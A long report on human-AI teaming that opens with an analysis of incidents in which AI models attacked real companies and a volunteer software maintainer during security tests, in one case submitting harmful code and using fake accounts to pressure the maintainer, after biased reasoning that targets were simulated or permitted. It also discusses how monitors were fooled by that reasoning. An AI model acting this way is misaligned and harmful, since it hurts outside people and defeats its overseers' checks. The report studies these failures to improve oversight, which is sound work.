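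These results are strong evidence against a simple mistake. They are less help in telling whether the model suspected the truth or had convinced itself otherwise, so we also need to examine its activations. At 234 points, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty in such passages than in a matched control (11.6% against 8.2%).

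Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. I would put even less weight on some of them. One description mentioned that a "real" payment page had loaded, which could mean the page worked, whether or not it was simulated. Descriptions of "building a justification for continuing" are also ambiguous, because Mythos 5 was writing one at the time. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but still regards this as the most worrying of the four incidents.

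### Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 knew its target was real. Its reasoning referred to a real website and real users, and when researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. 75% of the time, it also said that it had permission. It usually reasoned that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

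The reruns fit this interpretation. In the original situation, the model took some action against the company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record of a long-established business made no real difference (67%). A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The false belief that mattered was about permission, so the model would have done well on a test of whether it recognised reality. Anthropic did not report activation readings for these runs.

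OpenAI's models have made the same mistake as Claude. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, in another test that Irregular ran, they broke into a real website that shared a name with a fictional company.

### The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6

After losing its target, the research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece counted 66%. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

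In July, Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. The decision looked lucky after the reruns, in which the model backed off within ten actions of recognising a real company only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off if researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did if they replaced the company's name with an invented one. The model's belief about whether the company was real clearly affected what it did, unlike the belief Mythos 5 stated.

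The model also admitted at least some bias every time researchers asked, but the question described how it had favoured one conclusion, which made an admission likely. The activations gave no sign of a hidden belief that the environment was real. At one point, when the model knew that its internet access was real, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was making excuses to continue. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence too. For most of the run, the model seems to have sincerely reached its conclusion through a biased reading of the evidence. It was also willing to stop when researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon the task, and always did so within four turns of losing its target.

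The early Opus 4.6 had tried to use such an exit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the exit from working. The model's reasoning never described the environment as simulated. In 87% of passages it treated its targets as part of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they were unrelated. Anthropic has not rerun this case with changed facts or reported activation readings. It considers the incident less worrying than the others, but that view is preliminary.

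### When internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a similar incident in July, but without the false statement about the internet. Its August *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

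In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a volunteer reviewer or owner of the code, to accept it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 had referred to the people involved as "personas". It may also have falsely believed that the challenge had no solution within the rules, because some prompts led the models to think so. That belief can't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the model had all the instructions it needed.

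In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much Mythos 5 would have had to know not to attack. They took the summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment. When asked, it usually answered with about four additions that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

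The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions doesn't prove that it knew the truth as it attacked. A question makes a model consider something it might otherwise not have. The answer shows what the model could have concluded from its information, but the copy that attacked may not have drawn that conclusion. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

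Järviniemi and colleagues also assessed the quality of the arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who used Claude would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the errors. The researchers knew the right answer when they made the list, which may have made bad arguments for the wrong answer easier to spot. Even so, they reached much the same view as Anthropic, that Mythos 5 favoured conclusions that let it finish the task.

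### Are newer models better, or better at recognising tests?

Both bodies then tried to provoke similar behaviour in simulations with a range of models.

| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of harm and its automated auditor tried to elicit them. Mythos 5 is the outlier in both columns. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why later models did better.

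Anthropic bases its case for training on an experiment. It had left some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure out of the final Mythos 5's training, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Järviniemi and colleagues are not convinced that training explains the improvement they measured. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of their runs. Later Claude models did so much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack.

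I think UK AISI's caution is justified. Anthropic's experiment shows that training can lower the score, but it also took place in simulations, and the extra tasks might have taught the model to recognise this kind of test. Measuring evaluation awareness in both versions would help to show whether they did. The measurement would have to distinguish between a model's suspicion that its targets are fake, which may make it more willing to attack them, and its suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave.

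An outside review may help. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and further transcripts. UK AISI is also giving METR the records of its own incident.

### What a live display would have needed to show

Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone had time to step in. A display of Mythos 5's stated beliefs would have done little good, because it would have shown "simulated", which Anthropic and Irregular also mistakenly believed. The evidence that the situation was real was in the network traffic, and people could have found it without reading the model.

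The model's belief becomes useful when it is shown next to that fact, because a person can then see the conflict. For Opus 4.7, the display would also have needed to show who the model thought had given it permission. An entry reading "real company, permission assumed, source unknown" would probably have led an operator to stop the run.

Automated monitors have a similar problem. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. So a monitor probably needs to judge the actions both with and without what the model wrote about them.

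Anthropic and UK AISI now monitor their tests as they run. Anthropic can also block an action before it takes effect, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whatever the model believes about where it is. If the model is told it has no access and notices that this is false, it has to work out what else might be false.

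## What do shared mental models do for a team, and can a machine share one?

Experienced teams can often coordinate without speaking. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that they can do this because they have a shared mental model, meaning that members' understandings of the task, the equipment and one another overlap. The psychologists described four models that a team needs to share.

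| Model | What members understand | Example from a two-person aircraft crew |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology they use | The radar often misses aircraft that fly low |
| Task | Procedures, strategies and likely conditions | A damaged aircraft turns for home before it attacks again |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities and habits of communication | The gunner calls out threats, and the pilot replies only to object |
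| Team | One another's knowledge, skills and weaknesses | The gunner is slow to read the radar when tired |

Suppose something hits the aircraft late in a long mission. The pilot turns for home and flies straight for a few extra seconds, because a tired gunner needs longer to check the radar. The gunner expects the turn and is already looking for low aircraft that the radar might miss. If the gunner had expected another attack, the two would have had to talk and might not have had time.

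Team members don't all need to know the same things. A surgeon can rely on an anaesthetist without being able to do the anaesthetist's job. "Transactive memory" is the knowledge that a team divides among its members, together with their awareness of who knows what.

### Evidence from simulators and combat teams

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000) tested the theory with 56 pairs of students who flew missions on a combat flight simulator. They report that pairs with more similar models of the task and of teamwork later worked together and performed better. Better teamwork, such as coordination and communication, accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance.

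DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams and about 18,000 people. They found strong positive relationships between a team's shared or well-divided knowledge and both its teamwork and its performance. Unlike in the simulator study, this knowledge helped predict performance even after they allowed for members' behaviour and motivation. The analysis covers transactive memory as well as shared mental models, so it supports the broader idea that a team's knowledge matters. It can't establish cause and effect, because people who work well together also learn more about one another.

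To measure how far people's mental models overlap, researchers usually ask them how closely various ideas are related. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, did this with 71 combat teams in the Singapore army that had been together for ten weeks. Each soldier received 14 statements about procedures and equipment, which make 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, and rated every pair from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The soldiers then did the same for 14 statements about teamwork. A program turned each set of ratings into a network with links between closely related statements. The similarity of two networks is

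similarity = links found in both networks / links found in either network

For example, if two soldiers' networks have six links each and share three, their similarity is 3 / (6 + 6 − 3) = 0.33. Lim and Klein averaged this figure over all the pairs in a team. To measure accuracy, they compared each soldier's network with one based on the ratings of three experienced captains.

Three weeks later, army assessors scored the teams on six exercises, such as reacting to an ambush. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with a team's score.

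| Subject of the mental model | Similarity to teammates | Similarity to the captains |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and equipment | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 18% of the variation in performance (0.42²). The teams' average similarity was also low, at 0.20 on both subjects, whereas the captains' networks for procedures and equipment had an average similarity of 0.71.

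Another limitation of the ratings is that they show which ideas people connect but not why. Two soldiers might both link trust with accepting the leader's decisions, one because he thinks obedience builds trust and the other because he obeys only leaders he trusts. Their networks would match, but they would behave differently under a bad leader.

### Agreement is not accuracy

If everyone in a team has an accurate model, their models must be similar. But similar models aren't always accurate, because people can share a mistake. For example, Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed that their security tests had no internet access.

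Suppose a rescue coordinator and a drone each have a record of ten yes-or-no facts about a damaged building, such as whether the north stairs are passable. The two records agree on nine facts, but both are wrong about four of them. Exactly one record is right about the tenth. The coordinator is therefore right about only five or six facts, despite 90% agreement with the drone.

Now suppose another coordinator and drone agree on only six facts, all true, and each is right about two of the other four.

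| | High agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on which the records agree | 9 | 6 |
| Agreed facts that are false | 4 | 0 |
| Facts that each has right | 5 or 6 | 8 |
| Errors left after someone checks every disagreement | 4 | 0 |

The records that agree less are more accurate, and their errors are easier to find because each one shows up as a disagreement. This advantage depends on the coordinator and the drone having separate sources of information. If the coordinator learns about the building only from the drone's display, the two records will agree almost perfectly, and the coordinator will have copied all the drone's errors.

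Experiments that measure only agreement can miss this problem. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) asked 90 people to decide whether a probe should land on Mars, with advice from a simulated AI system. The researchers measured shared awareness by how often a person's first decision matched the system's. They designed the system to always be right, so agreeing with it was the same as being right. They acknowledge that this would not hold in practice.

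Initial agreement with the system was mostly 80% to 95% among people who had seen information about satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, and 60% to 85% among people who hadn't. After people saw the system's answer, agreement averaged about 90% in both groups, because those who hadn't seen the information often switched to that answer. Final agreement therefore couldn't be used to tell people who understood the situation from people who deferred to the system and would have been wrong if it had been.

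Human pairs can also feel that they understand each other better without doing the task any better. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one person in each of 25 pairs had a map showing a route and guided a partner in drawing that route on another map. In 13 of the pairs, the guide could watch the drawing live. These pairs reported better mutual understanding throughout, but on average 65% of each final drawing lay on the correct route, compared with 67% for the other pairs. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

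One way to include accuracy is to measure situation awareness instead of the more lasting mental model. Researchers can pause a simulation, ask each team member what is going on, and compare the answers with the facts. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes shared situation awareness as easier to measure objectively than shared mental models. It also predicts many mismatches between people and AI systems, which have different sensors and interpret what they detect differently.

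### Learning when the machine will be wrong

The fourth model in the theory covers a teammate's strengths and weaknesses. For someone who works with an AI system, this mostly means knowing when the system is likely to be wrong.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn when an AI system is wrong in a 2019 experiment with a simulated assembly line. For each object, participants could accept the system's recommendation on whether it was defective or decide for themselves. Accepting a wrong answer cost them more than accepting a right one earned. The researchers changed the pattern of the system's errors while keeping its overall accuracy the same. Participants did better when a simple rule described the errors, for example if the system was wrong about small red objects. They also did better when the system was wrong every time the rule applied instead of only sometimes.

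A team can therefore do better with a system whose errors are predictable than with an equally accurate one whose errors are scattered. In a second paper from the same year, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can raise an AI system's accuracy while lowering its team's. Suppose a system judges 100 objects and gets 20 wrong, all of them red. A worker who has learned this checks every red object by hand and accepts the other answers. If the worker's checks are always correct, the team gets all 100 right.

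The developer then installs a version that gets 90 right. It is correct about every red object but wrong about ten blue ones that the old version got right. The worker, who has no reason to suspect a change, still checks the red objects and accepts the wrong answers for the blue ones. The system's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the team's falls from 100% to 90%.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as follows:

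compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Here the score is 70 / 80 = 0.875. An update that only corrected old errors would score 1. The researchers found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates on data about criminal reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They propose adding a penalty during training for any error the old version did not make. A larger penalty protects more of what users have learned, but may make the new version less accurate than it could have been. Developers could instead tell users what has changed, if they can describe the new errors as simply as "it is now wrong about some blue objects".

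### Teams with AI members

In *Let's Think Together!*, Beau Schelble and colleagues compared three-person teams with teams in which AI systems replaced one or two of the people. The teams shared out scarce resources in a simulated emergency response. Mixed teams built up a common understanding step by step, much as human teams did, and communication sped this up in both. Stating goals openly and talking about actions were particularly helpful in mixed teams.

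But people trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team had less common understanding. Measured similarity between mental models was also inconsistent in the mixed teams. A person who joins a human team usually adjusts to its habits after a few rounds, but an AI system does so only if its designers made it able to. This may partly explain the inconsistency, though the experiment was not designed to isolate that effect.

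For a team of robots, a shared mental model can be a data structure. In 2020, Felix Gervits and colleagues tested one in a simulated spacecraft, where a person worked with two robots. Teams did better when the robots had a common record of goals, tasks and the state of the spacecraft. When one robot detected a fault, the other could act on it immediately, and the person didn't have to repeat information or keep track of what each robot had recorded.

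Sharing a record like this avoids mismatches between the robots, but it also spreads errors instantly. If one robot records a working part as broken, both will act on the mistake. The person isn't connected to the record, so someone still has to design a way to keep the person's understanding consistent with it.

### Finding the fewest corrections

In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, called model reconciliation. A robot's plan may look foolish to a person whose model of the situation differs from the robot's. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one available.

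For example, a robot in the kitchen has to get to the bedroom, and there are three routes.

| Route | Owner's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | 3 minutes | Impossible, because a door is shut |
| Through the living room | 5 minutes, because of a thick rug | 4 minutes, because the rug has gone |
| Through the study | Impossible, because a door is locked | 4.5 minutes, because the door is open |

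The robot sets off through the living room. This looks like a mistake to the owner, who expects the hall to be two minutes faster. The robot's model and the owner's differ in three facts, and the algorithm tries correcting the owner's model one fact at a time. Telling the owner that the rug has gone, or that the study is open, would still leave the hall as the fastest route. Telling the owner that the hall door is shut leaves the living room as the only route, so the algorithm stops there and the robot gives that fact as its explanation.

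If no single correction had worked, the algorithm would have tried pairs and then all three. In general, for a plan π and a set of corrections E, it looks for the smallest E that satisfies

cost of π in (owner's model + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (owner's model + E)

The shortest explanation may stop working once the owner learns more. If the owner later notices that the study is open, the route through it will seem to take 4.5 minutes, compared with 5 through the living room, and the robot's choice will look wrong again. A more cautious version of the algorithm looks for the smallest set of corrections that would still justify the choice after any further correction. Here it would also mention the missing rug, which brings the living room route down to 4 minutes.

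Three differences give only 2³ = 8 possible sets of corrections, but 20 give more than a million, and the algorithm has to recompute the best plan for each set it tries. Practical versions therefore use shortcuts to search fewer sets. They also need a planner with explicit facts and costs, which a network that turns camera images directly into movements lacks.

A more basic problem is that the algorithm corrects the owner's model to match the robot's, whether or not the robot's is right. If a faulty sensor makes an open door look shut, the explanation will pass the error on to the owner. But the explanation also shows which fact the plan depends on, so an owner standing in the hall could see that the door is open and would know what to correct in the robot's model.

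### The machine's model of the person

To choose a useful correction, the robot also needs to estimate what the owner already believes. If the owner knows that the door is shut and is puzzled by something else, hearing about the door won't help.

Chen and colleagues used their map experiment to test how well language models make such estimates. Participants had labelled each of their actions with how they saw the team's goal, their partner's intentions and their own reasons. Six language models then tried to predict these labels from the record of the session, including the participant's earlier labels. When the guide could see the drawing, Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly predicted the drawing partner's view of the team's goal 75% of the time, but the guide's only 48% of the time. It correctly predicted the drawing partner's reasons for their own actions 56% of the time, and the guide's 27% of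 the time.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Always choosing the most common label for the team's goal would have been right roughly 57% of the time, averaged over both roles. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on other sessions reached 81% for the person drawing but only 37% for the guide. The researchers suggest that guides do more silent planning, which leaves few traces in the record, while the people drawing mostly respond to explicit instructions.

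A chatbot's estimate of its user can also affect its answers without the user seeing it. Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2023 that chatbots should display two parts of their world models, the "User Model" and the "System Model". A 53-year-old in London who asks for advice about clothes would want to know if the chatbot's User Model describes a teenager in Cleveland. The System Model might show whether the chatbot is writing fiction or fact. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested an alert when part of the model suddenly changes, and simple gauges and dials, partly to remind people that they are dealing with a machine. They warned that even an accurate display could be unwelcome, for example if it showed a programmer a low estimate of their skill.

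At that point the proposal was speculative and had not been tested with users. TalkTuner, the prototype in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, put the User Model into practice. Linear probes read a Llama chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and a panel beside the conversation showed the estimates and updated them after each message. When a user changed an estimate, the software adjusted the chatbot's activations along that probe's direction, much as researchers edited discs in Othello-GPT, and the chatbot answered as if the new value were true.

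In a study with 19 participants, a chatbot's estimates of users' attributes were right 78% of the time on average after six turns of conversation, though less often for women. Participants liked being able to see and change the estimates on a panel, and some discovered biased answers by switching an attribute and asking again. Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that seven participants said the panel made the chatbot more transparent. Some were uneasy that a chatbot was guessing their attributes at all, but one said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

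TalkTuner's display is easier to check than most others in this report because users already know their own age and education and can spot a wrong estimate immediately. A passenger looking at a robotaxi's screen, by contrast, has to compare it with the street. TalkTuner also has the person correct the machine, the reverse of model reconciliation.

The panel may partly show the probes' own predictions instead of the chatbot's model, since Garg's text-only classifier was nearly as accurate as the probes. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the prototype worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. The edits are better evidence of the chatbot's model than the accuracy figures, since changing an activation changed the chatbot's answers. But the direction that makes a chatbot write for a stereotypical older person may not be the one it normally uses to track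 a user's age.

### Does a machine have anything to share?

Some researchers object to the idea of a machine as a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" misleads people about what machines can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that people are in control. A related objection is that a mental model is a person's understanding. If a machine understands nothing, it has no mental model to share, and talk of sharing one is only a metaphor.

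The National Academies committee replies that a team member is defined by what it does. Military teams have long included dogs, though nobody expects a dog to search a building the way a person does. A helmet or map, however useful, is not a teammate because it does not act independently or adapt to what others do. The committee also rejects the idea that calling a machine a teammate gives it the same responsibility or authority as a person.

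*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by separating human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of people's and machines' actions. If a robot's map marks the hall door as shut and its owner also thinks the door is shut, neither will plan to go through the hall, whether or not the robot understands what a door is.

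This reply is convincing about coordination, but it doesn't show that results from human teams apply to machines. When people notice that they have misunderstood each other, they usually stop and ask. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models did less than people to check that they had been understood, and seemed to assume that they had. A person and a machine with a similarity of 0.20 may therefore not cope as well as two people with the same score, who may keep repairing misunderstandings.

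The overlap is also harder to measure when one teammate is a machine. A language model could rate the 91 pairs of statements that Lim and Klein gave to soldiers, and a program could turn its ratings into a network. But the belief that Mythos 5 stated about its surroundings had little influence on what it did, and a language model's ratings might have no more influence on its behavior. Similarity to a machine's stated model is useful only if someone has checked, for example by an intervention, that the machine acts on that model.

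### When the task changes

A team can build a good shared understanding and then lose it as the work moves on. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe a cycle in which a team builds a common basis for action, acts on it, drifts apart and rebuilds it. They developed the idea from studying two small teams in 2026 and from their own use of AI agents.

One scientific team stored its notes, definitions and specifications in a repository that both people and agents could read. Before starting an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question, which revealed a disagreement they had not noticed. But much of the discussion that followed such questions never reached the repository. When someone else took over the work, they could see what the agent had produced but often not why the team had wanted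 it.

The members of one machine-learning team met regularly and left their meetings believing they had the same objective. Between meetings, they came to understand the priorities and what would count as success differently, without anyone noticing. AI agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

By contrast, the researchers' own repository preserved too much. It contained transcripts of 186 meetings, along with written goals that agents consulted first. The team's thinking developed in the meetings, but the written goals often stayed the same, so an agent could follow a goal exactly and still do work that nobody wanted any more. Such a goal is out of date, like the record of the moved chair in the first section, but it describes people's intentions, and a camera can't detect when those change.

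Giving agents more stored context may not solve this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which files of background information made coding agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success. They suggest that systems instead record the reasons for important decisions, and show whether a goal is still current and who has accepted it. Constant checking would take too much of people's time, so they suggest that systems ask for confirmation mainly at "consequential moments", when an action depends on something that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. A handover from one person to another is a typical case. They have not yet tested whether teams that follow this advice do better work.

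## Do people and machines perform better together when people can see the machine's view?

People who can see what a machine perceives and expects should be better at deciding when to rely on it. Whether this improves results depends partly on the comparison. Joint performance is what a person and a machine achieve together, compared with what each achieves alone, and the pair can easily do better than one but worse than the other.

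*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and classified pictures of birds in the other. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
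| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judged the hotel reviews much more accurately with the AI system than without it, but the system alone was more accurate still. With the birds, the person and the system did better together than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement on the better of the two "human–AI synergy". Augmentation is the right standard if the law or safety requires a person to make the decision. If either could do the job alone, pairing them is worthwhile only if it produces synergy.

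Experiments on displays usually compare how the same people and machine perform together with more or less information on the screen. This isolates the effect of the display. But a pair can improve with a better display and still do worse than the machine alone, and experimenters can't detect this if they measure only the pair.

### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments follow a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory, described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Chen, Procci and colleagues started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and asked what a machine would have to show for a person to reach each level with respect to the machine itself.

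| Level | What the machine shows | Example: a program recommends a drone for a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | Send the blue drone to search the harbour |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The blue drone is faster, though rain on its route will raise its fuel use |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | The drone should arrive in 12 minutes, but fog may slow it down |

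A machine's world model can provide information at any of these levels, such as the drone's current position, the rain on its route or its arrival time.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can skip one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted result. They also warn that each addition gives people more to read, which adds to their workload unless the machine also does some of their work, such as calculating a plan's chance of success.

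They do not expect transparency to increase trust, because someone who sees more of an unreliable machine ought to trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a display that merely raises trust ratings has not succeeded.

### Better results without catching more errors

Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice are separate skills, and a display can improve one without the other. Suppose a machine recommends one of two plans on 100 occasions and is right on 75 of them. People accept 90% of the correct advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice, so the number of right decisions is

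75 × 0.90 + 25 × 0.60 = 67.5 + 15 = 82.5

In general, if the machine is right a fraction a of the time, and people accept a fraction h of its correct advice and reject a fraction r of its wrong advice, then

joint accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a new display raises the acceptance of correct advice to 96% and changes nothing else. People then make 87 right decisions (72 + 15), a clear improvement, but they still follow ten wrong recommendations. If another display leaves acceptance of correct advice at 90% and raises the rejection of wrong advice to 78%, people also make 87 right decisions (67.5 + 19.5), but they follow only 5.5 wrong recommendations.

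The difference matters if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose following wrong advice does 10 units of harm, because it sends a drone into a storm, and rejecting correct advice does 1 unit, because a slower drone does the job. The total harm with the original display is 10 × 10 + 7.5 × 1 = 107.5 units. The first new display reduces it to 103 and the second to 62.5, though their accuracy is identical.

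### An experiment with 131 students

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Western Australia whose results were close to the first pattern. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles by weighing each vehicle's travel time, its fuel consumption and how easily others could spot it. The importance of each factor varied by mission, so one might count for 80% and the others for 10% each. Students also had to allow for conditions such as rain on a vehicle's route, and ignore conditions elsewhere on the map.

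A program called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles, and students had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. Students knew that it was only "reasonably reliable", and after each mission they learned whether it had been right.

Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed the importance the Recommender gave each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of its scores. It listed the conditions the Recommender took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each condition.

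This display included the Recommender's mistakes. If the Recommender left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and if it got the effect of rain wrong, the graph showed the wrong number. A student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. A mistake did not always mean the advice was wrong, because in 10% of the missions with correct advice the Recommender made a mistake too small to change the answer.

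| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 58 | 61 |

Every difference was statistically reliable except the one for wrong advice. (One table in the original paper swapped the two acceptance rates, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) fixed in a *Correction*.) When the advice is right 75% of the time, these rates give 82.5 right decisions in 100 with low transparency and 86.5 with high transparency.

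The students had not simply become more agreeable, or they would have accepted more wrong advice too. To separate judgement from agreeableness, Tatasciore and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. A more negative c means the person is more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it is good or bad.

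High transparency raised the students' average d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, meaning they judged the advice better, and moved c from −0.25 to −0.39, meaning they were also more inclined to accept it. Both changes led them to accept correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, better judgment led to more rejections but the greater inclination to accept led to fewer, which explains why the rejection rate hardly changed.

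Even with high transparency, students followed 27% of the wrong advice, although the mistake that caused it was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always examine such a display closely enough to check the advice. To catch the error, students had to compare the graph with the map, because the bars showed the same faulty scores the Recommender had used and so favoured the vehicle it recommended.

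### Did the students need the Recommender?

The students first completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender, which gives a rough idea of how well people did alone. Tatasciore and colleagues report that those who would later see confidence information chose the right vehicle 82% of the time and the others 84%, or about 83% overall.

| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 75% |
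| Student alone, in practice | 83% |
| Together, low transparency | 82.5% |
| Together, high transparency | 86.5% |

The students were no more accurate with the low-transparency display than they had been alone, though they decided about two seconds faster. The pair did better with the high-transparency display than in either of those conditions. This comparison probably overstates the pair's advantage, because the students would have improved over 200 missions even without advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also did not test these differences.

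The practice results also suggest that wrong advice was harmful. Students chose the right vehicle 83% of the time when working alone, but only 72% or 73% of the time when the Recommender gave wrong advice. Some of this gap may be because the missions that the Recommender got wrong were harder. The rest would be harm from the wrong advice, which right advice on other missions has to make up for if the pair is to do better than the student alone.

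### Showing how confident the machine is

Of the 131 students, 67 also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the figures were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender was right in 45 of the 50 where it was highly confident and in 30 of the 50 where it was somewhat confident.

This information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. The students did use it, however.

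| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

Students were more suspicious when the Recommender's confidence was lower, so they caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct advice. High confidence had the opposite effects. Across all missions, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the confidence figure did not make the more transparent display any more useful, although Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low figure might prompt students to study the graphs.

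The students could not have gained much from these confidence levels. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and ignored the rest, choosing for themselves with the 83% accuracy they had in practice, they would have made 45 + 50 × 0.83 = 86.5 right decisions in 100, compared with the actual 85 or so.

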